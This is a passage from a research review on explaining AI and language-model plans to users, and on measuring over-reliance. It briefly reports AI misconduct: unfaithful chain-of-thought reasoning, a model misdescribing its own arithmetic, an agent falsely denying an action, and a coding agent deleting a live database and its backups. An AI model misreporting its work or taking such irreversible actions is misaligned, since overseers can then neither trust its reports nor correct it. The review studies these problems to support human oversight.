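A misread question can lead to a correct answer about the wrong thing. A dispatcher who asks about T1 and gets a correct explanation about T3 may not notice. The simplest check is to show the question as interpreted above the answer (for example, "Why did T2 go to the grocer first, rather than to the butcher?"), with a button to correct it.

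An assistant that explains plans should ask what the user means when a question is too vague to answer. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, tested an assistant that explains tree-search plans for a rover looking for ice on the Moon. Their 115 test questions included vague ones such as "is it safe?" and "make it faster". The assistant chose correctly between answering, asking and refusing 79.1 per cent of the time. The same language model without any tools or instructions scored 78.0 per cent, because most of the questions called for an answer and it nearly always gave one. Developers should therefore score the vague questions separately.

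### Missing evidence

Tree search spends little time on unpromising actions, so its record may contain almost nothing about the action a user asks about. A language model that answers anyway has to guess. Lu and colleagues' rules correctly identified, for all 21 questions, whether there was enough evidence to answer, although they did not test the extra simulations separately. A developer could set a minimum number of simulations for any comparison and have the system tell the user when an action has fewer.

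The rover study measured how much the answers improve with evidence. For answers written by OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the table shows the share of factual claims that the simulation or the planner's results supported.

| What the language model had | Supported claims |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| Instructions to stick to the evidence | 56.1% |
| Instructions, and tools for running the planner | 72.6% |
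| Instructions, tools, mission documents and the planner's code and data | 90.9% |

The remaining errors mostly concerned things that the planner did but the documents did not discuss, such as tacking, in which the rover zigzags because its cameras work badly when it drives straight towards or away from the low sun. Answers to "why" questions also varied with the wording. When asked in different ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty about it, the assistant sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes wrongly claimed that uncertainty was only a tiebreaker. The assistant was therefore least reliable on the questions that most needed an explanation, and more reliable on simple ones such as how long the plan would take.

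Some systems give the language model only a description of the task and leave it to work out why an action was good. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested whether three open models could do this. They calculated the exact chances of success and the best and worst actions for seven small problems, then asked the models about them. Qwen3.5 scored 85 per cent, Gemma 4 31B scored 70 and the much smaller Gemma 3 1B scored 43, while random answers scored 51.

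These averages hide large differences between problems. Qwen3.5 scored 99 per cent on the puzzle of ferrying a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, which was probably in its training data. It scored 59 per cent on scheduling jobs before a deadline, compared with 53 per cent for random answers. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases, so everyday questions might be easier. But naming the worst action was one of the hardest tasks overall, which matters because users often ask about actions that the planner rejected.

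### A wrong figure and a missing move

Lu and colleagues print one explanation in full. The user had asked why the character moved left. According to the explanation, left had the highest average value, and the search had rejected down and right because of their high risk. A list of the data followed.

| Move | Risk given in the reasons | Risk given in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Left (chosen) | – | 58.4% |
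| Down | 34.1% | 78.4% |
| Right | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Up | – | – |

The risk of moving down cannot be both 34.1 and 78.4 per cent. If the lower figure is correct, down was the safest of the three moves, and the search can't have rejected it for being too risky. If the higher figure is correct, moving left was still only 1.6 percentage points less risky than moving right, which is not a strong reason to prefer it.

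A program could catch this error by comparing every number in the explanation with the saved tree. It could also prevent such errors by leaving gaps in the language model's sentences and filling in the figures itself. In the rover study, a similar comparison would have caught an invented figure. The plan took 20.15 of the 24 hours available, and a user asked how much time was left. GPT-5.4 correctly answered 3.85 hours. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 added that one part of the route contributed 1.4 of those hours, a figure that none of its tools had produced.

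An explanation can contain correct figures and still give the wrong reason for an action. Tree search compares actions by their average value, so the risk of falling into a hole matters only as far as it lowers that average. An explanation that gives risk as a separate reason wrongly implies that the planner also compared the risks on their own. Developers should list what the planner compares and reject any reason that is not on the list.

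The explanation also never mentions moving up. Lu and colleagues point out that the user cannot tell whether a missing action was impossible, barely explored or forgotten. A program can check that the explanation covers every possible action listed in the record. An explanation that covered all of twenty trucks would be tedious to read, so it could cover the closest alternative and any truck the user asked about, then state how many others it leaves out.

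The researchers' test might not catch any of these problems. It checked whether each explanation mentioned the chosen action, the action in the question and the risk, and 15 of the 21 explanations passed every check. (The detailed counts differ slightly between the paper's text and its table.) The frozen-lake example shows that an explanation can mention all three and still be wrong about them, so 15 is not a count of correct explanations.

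### Using one language model to check another

Checking hundreds of explanations by hand takes a long time, so researchers often use a second language model as a judge. The rover team compared the verdicts of its judge models with its own on 50 answers. Claude Opus 4.8's verdicts matched the team's 87.8 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4's matched only 50 per cent of the time, which was no better than chance after allowing for how common each verdict was.

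The two models' scores are hard to compare because different judges produced them. GPT-5.4's answers scored 90.9 per cent with the better judge. Claude's answers scored only 65.3 per cent, but they were judged by GPT-5.4, which had failed the researchers' own test of judges. Ho and colleagues treat the lower score as evidence that Claude's answers were less faithful, and point to its tendency to add invented details. Claude may have this tendency, but GPT-5.4's judgements are too unreliable to show how much difference it made.

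The 90.9 per cent figure may overstate how often whole answers are faithful. The paper's abstract presents it as the share of faithful responses, but the method section defines it as the share of supported claims. If each claim has a 90.9 per cent chance of being right and errors are independent, an answer with five claims has a 62 per cent chance of containing no errors. Shorter answers are therefore more likely to be entirely correct. Comparing a claim exactly with the planner's records is better than using a judge when those records contain the relevant fact.

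### Writing for a particular reader

An accurate explanation can still be too technical. *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models* (2026) has a language model rewrite formal comparisons of robot plans, with instructions to make them shorter and simpler without changing their meaning. These instructions don't ensure that the meaning is preserved. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns that when language models turn accurate explanations into stories, they may leave out causes, invent them or read too much into the data. For example, "T1 would take ten minutes longer because the meat would spoil on the short route" might become "T1 is slower", which is false because T1 is as fast as T2 on the same road. Developers should therefore check the simplified text as well as the original explanation.

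In *Mind the Prompt*, Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues (2026) tested explanations adapted to different readers. A language model wrote 72 explanations of plans for robots and people on a construction site and a farm. It aimed each explanation at an AI expert, a specialist in finance or administration, or a non-expert. Five computer scientists then tried to identify the intended reader. They were right in 49.8 per cent of cases for the construction plans and 62.4 per cent for the farm plans, compared with about 33 per cent expected from random guessing.

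The raters found explanations for non-experts hardest to recognise, identifying 36.7 per cent of them for construction and 23.3 per cent for farming. One likely reason is that the explanations still contained terms such as "Pareto optimality". This was partly because the researchers' instructions asked the model to explain to every reader the "Pareto front", a set of best trade-offs between cost and the chance of success.

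Recognising who an explanation is for is also different from understanding it, and none of the five raters was a lay user. In a separate study of 32 people, 13 non-experts rated an explanation and then a second version with the tone, format and level of detail they had asked for. For the construction plans, 16 of their 39 ratings went up and 13 went down, so the changes made little difference overall. A program can flag technical terms and codes, but only lay readers can show whether the rest makes sense. A developer can test this by asking them what would happen if, for example, T2's refrigeration failed.

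### Whether language models can plan

If a language model makes the plan itself, the plan needs checking before the explanation does. In tests by Corrêa and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more tasks than the best search planner, and some of the language models' valid plans had more than 200 steps.

The results varied by type of task. Gemini solved all 45 tasks in the Spanner domain, where the best search planner solved 38. It solved 30 of the 45 transport tasks, compared with 33 for the best search planner, but only 16 of the 45 rover tasks, compared with 34. When the researchers disguised the names, Gemini's written reasoning showed that it still recognised four of the eight domains from their structure, so familiarity may have helped there. But it also did nearly as well as before on the other four.

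Two later papers compare language models that write plans with systems in which the language model describes the problem and a search planner solves it. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that writing plans directly can be competitive in some domains but is much less stable across them. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that language models still struggle to write workable plans for complex problems. Both papers use openly available models, some of them small, so their results don't contradict those for Gemini. The best language models can plan, but how dependable they are on a given kind of problem is still disputed, as is whether they justify using far more computing power than a search planner.

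Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, even a slow one, and did not test problems with times or quantities. Before a dispatcher relies on a language-model planner's claim that 25 minutes is the fastest possible delivery, a search planner that guarantees the best plan should confirm it.

### Whether stated reasoning shows what decided the answer

Many language models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that treating a chain of thought as a record of how the model reached its decision requires separate evidence, because the text may leave out what decided the answer or include steps that had no effect on it. They found that 14 of 37 recent papers on autonomous systems depended on treating it as such a record.

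One way to test a model's stated reasoning is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues, which Barez and colleagues describe, the hint was a suggested answer. The models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Such tests may exaggerate the problem. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model may fail to mention a hint because it had limited room to write, not because its reasoning was misleading.

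Other researchers examined the internal computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model answered correctly, partly by using memorised patterns for sums of roughly that size. When asked how it had found the answer, it wrongly said that it had added the digits and carried the one, as children learn to do at school.

There is also evidence in favour of models' explanations. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. Eighteen models answered questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained their answers. Five other models then predicted each model's answer for a similar patient, with and without seeing the explanation. The researchers measured the share of possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

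gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 80 to 86 per cent, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 30 per cent. The actual gains ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, so every model's explanations were informative on average. But between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer.

One of the misleading explanations concerned a driving decision. GPT-5.2 had to choose between going straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It went straight on, explaining that it would not take active measures when the same number of people would die either way. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved, even though the numbers were still equal.

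Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one that a different model had written for the same answer. The gains fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 30–36 per cent to 28–33 per cent. They conclude that models have some special knowledge of themselves. The small drop also suggests that about nine-tenths of the benefit came from having a sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it.

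A model's written reasoning may deserve more trust when the model needed it to reach its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't do the task without it, but that models also keep writing long after settling on an answer. A model might therefore choose between two trucks immediately and add its reasons afterwards, but depend on its written steps to plan a route with twenty stops. Explanations of complex decisions can still be unreliable. *TriEx* (2026) compared the stated reasons of game-playing models with facts such as the odds, and found more contradictions and implausible justifications as the situations grew more complex.

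A correct answer does not prove that the model's explanation of it is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found no consistent link between whether an answer was correct and whether the reasoning behind it was faithful. Models can also misreport their actions. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied taking an action.

### Testing a model's reasons for its own plan

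*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a test that needs no access to the model's inner workings. The tester changes the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. Suppose a language-model planner chooses T2, and its explanation is that T2 keeps the meat cold. The tester then gives it the same problem, except that T1 has refrigeration and T2 does not. If the model still chooses T2, refrigeration did not determine its choice.

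The opposite test changes something that should make no difference, such as the trucks' names or the order in which they appear. If the choice changes, the explanation has left something out. The tester should run each version several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question.

A dispatcher with a truck waiting has no time to run these tests, but mainly needs to know whether the plan is good, which doesn't require knowing how the language model arrived at it. A program can check "T2 can take the short route because it keeps the meat cold" against the planning model, whichever planner chose T2, because the statement is about trucks and roads. If the explanation is instead "I chose T2 because it keeps the meat cold", it describes the language model's own reasoning, and the system should not present it as fact unless someone has tested it.

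## Testing whether users accept good plans and correct bad ones

Even when an explanation accurately describes the planner's reasoning, a dispatcher can still approve a plan that spoils the meat. To test whether explanations help, researchers have to give people both good and bad plans and record which ones they accept and which they correct.

### A hundred plans, half of them wrong

A hypothetical test gives dispatchers 100 delivery plans, of which 50 are right and 50 contain a mistake that a careful dispatcher could catch, such as sending unrefrigerated meat on the 25-minute route. Some dispatchers get no explanation, some get a persuasive one that makes every plan sound sensible, and some get an informative one that names the facts the plan depends on.

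| | Right plans accepted | Wrong plans accepted | All plans accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 40 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 65 | 40 + 25 = 65 |
| Persuasive explanation | 48 of 50 | 38 of 50 | 86 | 48 + 12 = 60 |
| Informative explanation | 42 of 50 | 10 of 50 | 52 | 42 + 40 = 82 |

A correct decision means accepting a right plan or rejecting a wrong one. A company that judged explanations by the number of plans accepted would rate the persuasive one highest, but dispatchers make five more mistakes with it than with no explanation. With the informative explanation, they accept 13 fewer plans than with no explanation and make 17 more correct decisions.

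Even the number of correct decisions can mislead, because it depends on how often the planner is right. Suppose 90 of the 100 plans were right and dispatchers accepted the same shares of right and wrong plans as before. The persuasive explanation would now lead to about 89 correct decisions and the informative one to about 84. But dispatchers given the persuasive explanation would accept about eight of the ten wrong plans and reject about four right ones, while those given the informative explanation would accept about two wrong plans and reject about 14 right ones. The informative explanation is still the better choice if accepting a wrong plan does more than about twice as much harm as rejecting a right one, which seems likely when the mistake spoils a load of meat.

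Researchers should therefore report two rates:

over-reliance = wrong plans accepted / all wrong plans

under-reliance = right plans rejected / all right plans

In the invented test, over-reliance is 50 per cent and under-reliance is 20 per cent when users get no explanation. With the persuasive explanation, over-reliance rises to 76 per cent and under-reliance falls to 4 per cent. With the informative explanation, over-reliance is 20 per cent and under-reliance is 16 per cent.

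### Four things to measure

| | How to measure it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | Take the explanation away and ask what would happen if T2's refrigeration failed | Whether the user applies this knowledge to a real plan |
| Task performance | Score the plan that the user finally sends out, and the time they took | Whether the user contributed anything, since a good planner scores well alone |
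| Trust | Ask how far the user agrees with statements such as "I can rely on this planner" | Whether the planner deserves it |
| Reliance | Record which right and wrong plans the user accepts, changes or rejects | Why the user did so |

Different causes of over-reliance call for different remedies. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that people may accept wrong advice by mistake or to avoid responsibility, not only because they trust the system too much. If a dispatcher approves a doubtful plan because people will blame the software, explaining more about T2 does not address the reason for the approval.

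Studies should also record whether users who reject a bad plan end up with a good one. A dispatcher might reject a plan that would spoil the meat, then send T3 on the same route and get no better result. Plans can also be partly right, with the best truck but a poor order of stops. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI (2025)* raises this difficulty for language models, whose answers may be partly correct or a matter of opinion. For a plan, researchers can record which steps the user kept and which they changed.

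### Why a trust score is not enough

The gap between trust and behaviour appeared in an early large comparison of explanation types. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022) had 286 people use advice from an AI agent to answer multiple-choice questions about imaginary people. One group received no explanations. Seven others each received a different kind, such as similar past cases, a flow chart, a table of probabilities, or a sentence describing what would have to change to make another answer more likely. The agent was wrong on five of the 14 main questions, and its explanations for those questions supported the wrong answer.

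People who rated the agent as more explainable also trusted it more (rank correlation of 0.56), though some people may give high ratings to everything. But neither these ratings nor the type of explanation affected how often people accepted right or wrong advice. The groups also did not differ significantly in trust or in the number of questions they answered correctly. A developer who collected only ratings might have concluded that making the agent more explainable would improve how people used it.

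With about 36 people per group, the study could reliably detect a difference between two groups only if it was about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so it can't rule out smaller effects. The paper also warns that several types of explanation may increase reliance on wrong advice. Participants' ratings of their agreement with wrong advice differed between some types, but the answers they chose did not.

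### When the explanation gives away the answer

*Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* measured people's trust in planners and whether they accepted or rejected the planners' plans. The plans were for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Thirty people each judged two plans from each of four planners. One was a search planner, which was always right. The other three used the language model GPT-4o, one without explanations, one with explanations, and one with the option of having the model rewrite part of the plan. Each of these three gave one right plan and one wrong plan. Participants earned a bonus for accepting right plans and rejecting wrong ones.

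| | Plans judged correctly, out of 2 | Final trust, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Search planner | 1.76 | 6.27 |
| Language model | 1.52 | 3.85 |
| Language model with explanations | 1.76 | No significant difference from 3.85 |
| Language model with rewriting | 1.38 | 4.45 |

Correctness had by far the largest effect on trust. Explanations significantly raised the share of plans that people judged correctly, from 76 to 88 per cent, without raising trust. This seems to be what an informative explanation should do.

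But the explanations revealed whether the plan was right before participants accepted or rejected it. One said that the plan was wrong because the robot had missed the steps for moving a ball. With the search planner and the plain language model, participants learned the answer only after deciding. The improvement may therefore show only that people can follow a verdict, and about one in eight judgements was still wrong.

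The researchers wrote these explanations by hand, knowing which plans were wrong. A real system that could identify the wrong plans would have no reason to offer them. Users need help when the system treats a wrong plan as correct and they could spot the error. In a fairer test, the explanations would describe what each step needs and does without saying whether the plan is correct, and users would make every decision at the same point.

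The search planner's judging score of 1.76 does not show that people examined its plans more carefully than the language model's, because someone who accepted every plan would score 2 out of 2 with the search planner and only 1 with the language model. The difference between 1.76 and 1.52 was also not significant (p = 0.071).

Rewriting seemed to raise trust and lower accuracy, though neither change was significant. The same model wrote the new steps, so there was no particular reason to expect the revised plan to be right. The researchers suggest that people may have assumed the revision had fixed the problem and looked less closely.

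### Five ways to correct a plan

A user who spots a bad plan needs some way to improve it, and each way depends on different information.

| Correction | Example | What the explanation has to reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Add a limit | "The butcher must have the meat within 20 minutes" | What the planner did not take into account, and what the limit would cost |
| Change the goals | Give up the early cereal delivery | Which goals conflict, and what giving one up would allow |
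| Report a wrong fact | "T2's refrigeration is broken" | The facts the plan depends on, and how recent they are |
| Edit the steps | Deliver the meat before the cereals | What each step is for, and which later steps need it |
| Stop the plan | Call the truck back | What is happening now, what comes next, and what nobody can undo |

The wrong kind of correction can leave the problem in place. If T2's refrigeration has failed, the dispatcher can edit today's plan so that T2 goes straight to the butcher. The meat will arrive in time, but tomorrow the planner will again send T2 to the grocer first. Reporting the fault corrects both plans. By contrast, a promise to one butcher should be entered as a limit for today rather than a permanent change to the model. A system can help by asking why the dispatcher is moving a step and offering to record the reason.

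Edits can also break a plan. If the dispatcher deletes a stop where the driver was going to collect a key, a later delivery that needs the key will fail. The program that checks validity should run after every edit and identify the step that no longer works.

Stopping a system is hard because the user has to notice the problem in time. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf (2026)*, which classifies failures in people's dealings with AI agents, treats not knowing what an agent is doing and not being able to pause or redirect it as separate problems. A stop button solves only the second. In one case the paper mentions, a coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read an explanation and intervened in that time, so a system should ask the user before taking any irreversible step.

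Stopping can also do harm. If T2's refrigeration has failed and the dispatcher halts it at the grocer, the meat keeps getting warmer. The system should show what state things would be in after the stop and suggest a safe next step.

Users also want to be able to recover after stopping an agent. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) reports that people often felt trapped once an agent started carrying out a poor plan. It recommends letting them review and edit the plan before the agent starts, then pause, stop or return to an earlier point while it runs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar requests from people who tried an agent that works in a web browser. Some wanted to change the faulty step and continue from there. When the agent asked for approval, some wanted to propose an alternative instead of only accepting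 or refusing.

### Letting users edit plans and supervise each step

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether such controls help. In the study, 248 people used an assistant that first wrote a plan and then carried it out in a simulation. The assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model. Its plans were flawed for three tasks (exchanging currency, paying a credit card bill and booking a television repair) and good for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan).

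The researchers let about half of the participants edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the rest had to use it as it was. They also let about half of each group supervise the assistant as it carried out the plan. These participants could approve each action, comment on it or specify a different one before the assistant took it. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. Everyone earned a 5p bonus for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

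The table compares the fully automatic assistant with the version that people could both edit and supervise. The researchers rated plan quality from 1 to 5. The two figures for edited plans come from the groups without and with supervision.

| Task | Original plan | Plan after editing | Correct results, automatic | Correct results, edited and supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency | 2.0 | 2.3 and 2.4 | 0% | 13% |
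| Credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 and 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Repair | 3.0 | 2.7 and 2.9 | 44% | 52% |
| Alarms | 5.0 | 4.3 and 4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Flights | 5.0 | 4.6 and 4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Trip | 5.0 | 4.7 and 4.6 | 6% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 3.6 and 3.7 | 54% | 56% |

Editing significantly improved the currency plan but made the repair plan and all three good plans worse. On average it lowered plan quality slightly. People who could only supervise got 53 per cent of results right, and people who could only edit got 47 per cent. The differences between the four averages were not significant.

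Users may need to know how an assistant carries out a plan before they can correct it. In the currency task, the request was to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions in one step, but the assistant could carry out only one action per step, so it missed one of them. Users could fix this by splitting the step, but few produced a correct result, even though the tutorial had explained the rule. He et al. suggest showing the resulting action next to each step, so that users could see that a transaction was missing before they approved the plan.

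The trip needed supervision instead, because its plan was good but the assistant often picked an itinerary that did not match the request. When users could not edit the plan, supervision raised the share of correct results from 6 to 23 per cent. Across the study, about a third of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan still ended in a wrong result, so approving a good plan does not guarantee that the assistant will carry it out properly.

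### Why involvement did not calibrate trust

He and colleagues also asked people whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. They counted trust as calibrated in two cases:

- the user answered yes, and the plan's quality rating was 5
- the user answered no, and the rating was below 5.

The average score was about 0.50 in all four groups, so editing and supervision made no difference. Half of the original plans were good, so someone who always answered yes would also score 0.50. The published figures imply that the two groups that could not edit trusted, on average, about 87 per cent of the good plans and about the same share of the flawed ones.

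One weakness of this measure is that it compares an answer about outcomes with a rating of the plan. It counts people as wrong if they trusted the credit card plan, although the automatic assistant paid the bill correctly 78 per cent of the time, and as right if they trusted the trip plan, although the assistant nearly always failed. The currency task avoids this problem because its original plan never produced the right result. Even so, 80 to 89 per cent of people who could not edit that plan trusted it.

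Average trust in the final results, measured by a separate question, ranged from 0.64 to 0.66, again with no significant benefit from involvement. Editing made the work more mentally demanding, rushed and frustrating, and supervision also added effort. People who took part in a stage were less confident about it. Lower confidence would be useful if people doubted the bad plans more than the good ones, but the trust results don't show that they did.

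The effect of editing on plan quality may be worse than the table shows. The researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Nobody who used the original plans could meet that criterion, so it removed only people whose editing had gone badly. When testing supervision, the researchers also left out cases in which editing had lowered the plan's quality. They conclude that supervision brings steadier benefits than editing, but supervision significantly raised the share of correct results only for the trip.

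Newer assistants would make fewer mistakes on tasks like these. That would improve the results, but users might also become less watchful.

### How bad results get past people

Recent studies of other AI tools help explain why people miss mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In one task, a web agent calculated whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. The agent gave a wrong answer in ten of the 12 completed attempts. In six, it had guessed a child's ticket price it could not find, and only three participants noticed.

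A second study compared ways of summarising what the agent had done. People recognised wrong answers 39 per cent of the time when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 per cent of the time when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted wrong answers often said the process looked reasonable. A dispatcher could likewise accept a plan whose steps follow sensibly from a false fact. The comparison is only suggestive, because each type of summary was used with different tasks.

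The researchers then built a new display around requirements and assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but not meaningfully more accurately. When they missed an error, they were more confident than people using the old display that the agent was right. The new display would probably have looked successful in a satisfaction survey because of the greater speed and confidence.

Confidence was just as poor a guide in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), a study in which 36 programmers each completed six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8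 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the error and 5.8 on the others.

A planner's validity check can mislead a dispatcher in a similar way, because it cannot detect that a fact in the model is out of date. A green tick beside the plan should therefore come with a note of what the program checked, such as "This plan works if T2's refrigeration is working."

People in the programming study became more watchful after an obvious failure, but perhaps not for long. They caught a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the next task, but in only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

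### Remedies for over-reliance

*Show me the evidence (2026)* describes two main ways to reduce over-reliance. One is to make users consider the evidence themselves. The other is to help them understand the system and its reliability, for example through explanations or statements of how certain it is.

Whether explanations help seems to depend on whether people can check them. In the first study in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 people had to find the missing panel in picture puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37 to 50 per cent after they saw the AI's answer but did not improve after the explanation, although their confidence rose only after the explanation. A second study, with 100 people, found that adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities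 to the AI's answer made no significant difference to accuracy.

Explanations worked much better for logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on six of the ten questions. Eighty people took part, 20 of them in each of four groups, including these two:

| | AI answer only | With a language model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's right answers | 62.5% | 89.2% |
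| Replaced its wrong answers with the right one | 27.5% | 47.5% |
| Correct overall | 48.5% | 72.5% |

People who saw only the AI's answers would have done better by always accepting them, which would have given 60 per cent. Those with explanations beat the AI alone, though they still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. (The paper prints identical test statistics for corrections and overall accuracy, so one of them may be a slip.)

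The results probably differ because readers can check a verbal argument line by line, whereas they still have to work out the pattern from a description of shapes. By this reasoning, "T2 can take the short route because it keeps the meat cold" should be more useful to a dispatcher who can check the refrigeration than to the butcher, who cannot.

The other approach is to make people think before they approve a plan. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final judgement, one group had to say what a step in the plan assumed, and another had to say what would happen if an important step failed or changed. A third group did both,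 and a fourth only clicked to continue.

People who answered the question about assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans. They did significantly better than those who answered the what-if question, but not significantly better than those who just clicked, so the study does not show that asking about assumptions is better than asking no question. Participants nevertheless rated the what-if question as more helpful.

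In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the question about assumptions instead roughly halved the odds of accurate feedback compared with no question. This analysis also has people doing better on the flawed plans than on the good ones, although the raw figures show the reverse. A coding error that swapped accurate and inaccurate answers would explain both reversals, but the paper does not mention this possibility. Until someone resolves the conflict, a company should test such a question on its own users before making every dispatcher answer it.

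### A checklist for a study

1. **Include a group without explanations.** Give it the same plans, facts and figures as the other groups, so that any difference comes from the explanation. The search-and-rescue study of map corrections lacked such a group.

2. **Include wrong plans.** Some should break a limit in the model, and others should rest on a fact that has changed or ignore something the user wants. Participants must have a fair chance of noticing each mistake. The driving study, for example, included no mistakes at all.

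3. **Ask for the decision at the right moment.** It should come after the explanation and before anyone reveals whether the plan is right, and at the same point in every group. Then ask those who reject a plan to correct it, and score the result.

4. **Give people a real reason to care.** A bonus can reflect what mistakes cost in practice. If accepting a bad plan costs ten times as much as rejecting a good one, a sensible participant should accept a plan only when they are more than 10/11, or about 91 per cent, sure of it. A bonus that treats both mistakes equally encourages people to accept anything they think is more likely right than wrong.

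5. **Keep the people who ignore the explanations.** Dropping them may have skewed the results of the family-planning studies. Any rule for excluding careless participants should apply equally to every group.

6. **Recruit enough people.** Suppose each person judges one wrong plan, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect. If explanations cut over-reliance from 50 to 20 per cent, as in the invented test, about 40 people per group are enough. If they cut it only from 50 to 40 per cent, each group needs nearly 400. Having each person judge several plans reduces these numbers, but ten judgements from one person are worth less than one judgement from each of ten people, because someone who trusts one bad plan is likely to trust the next.
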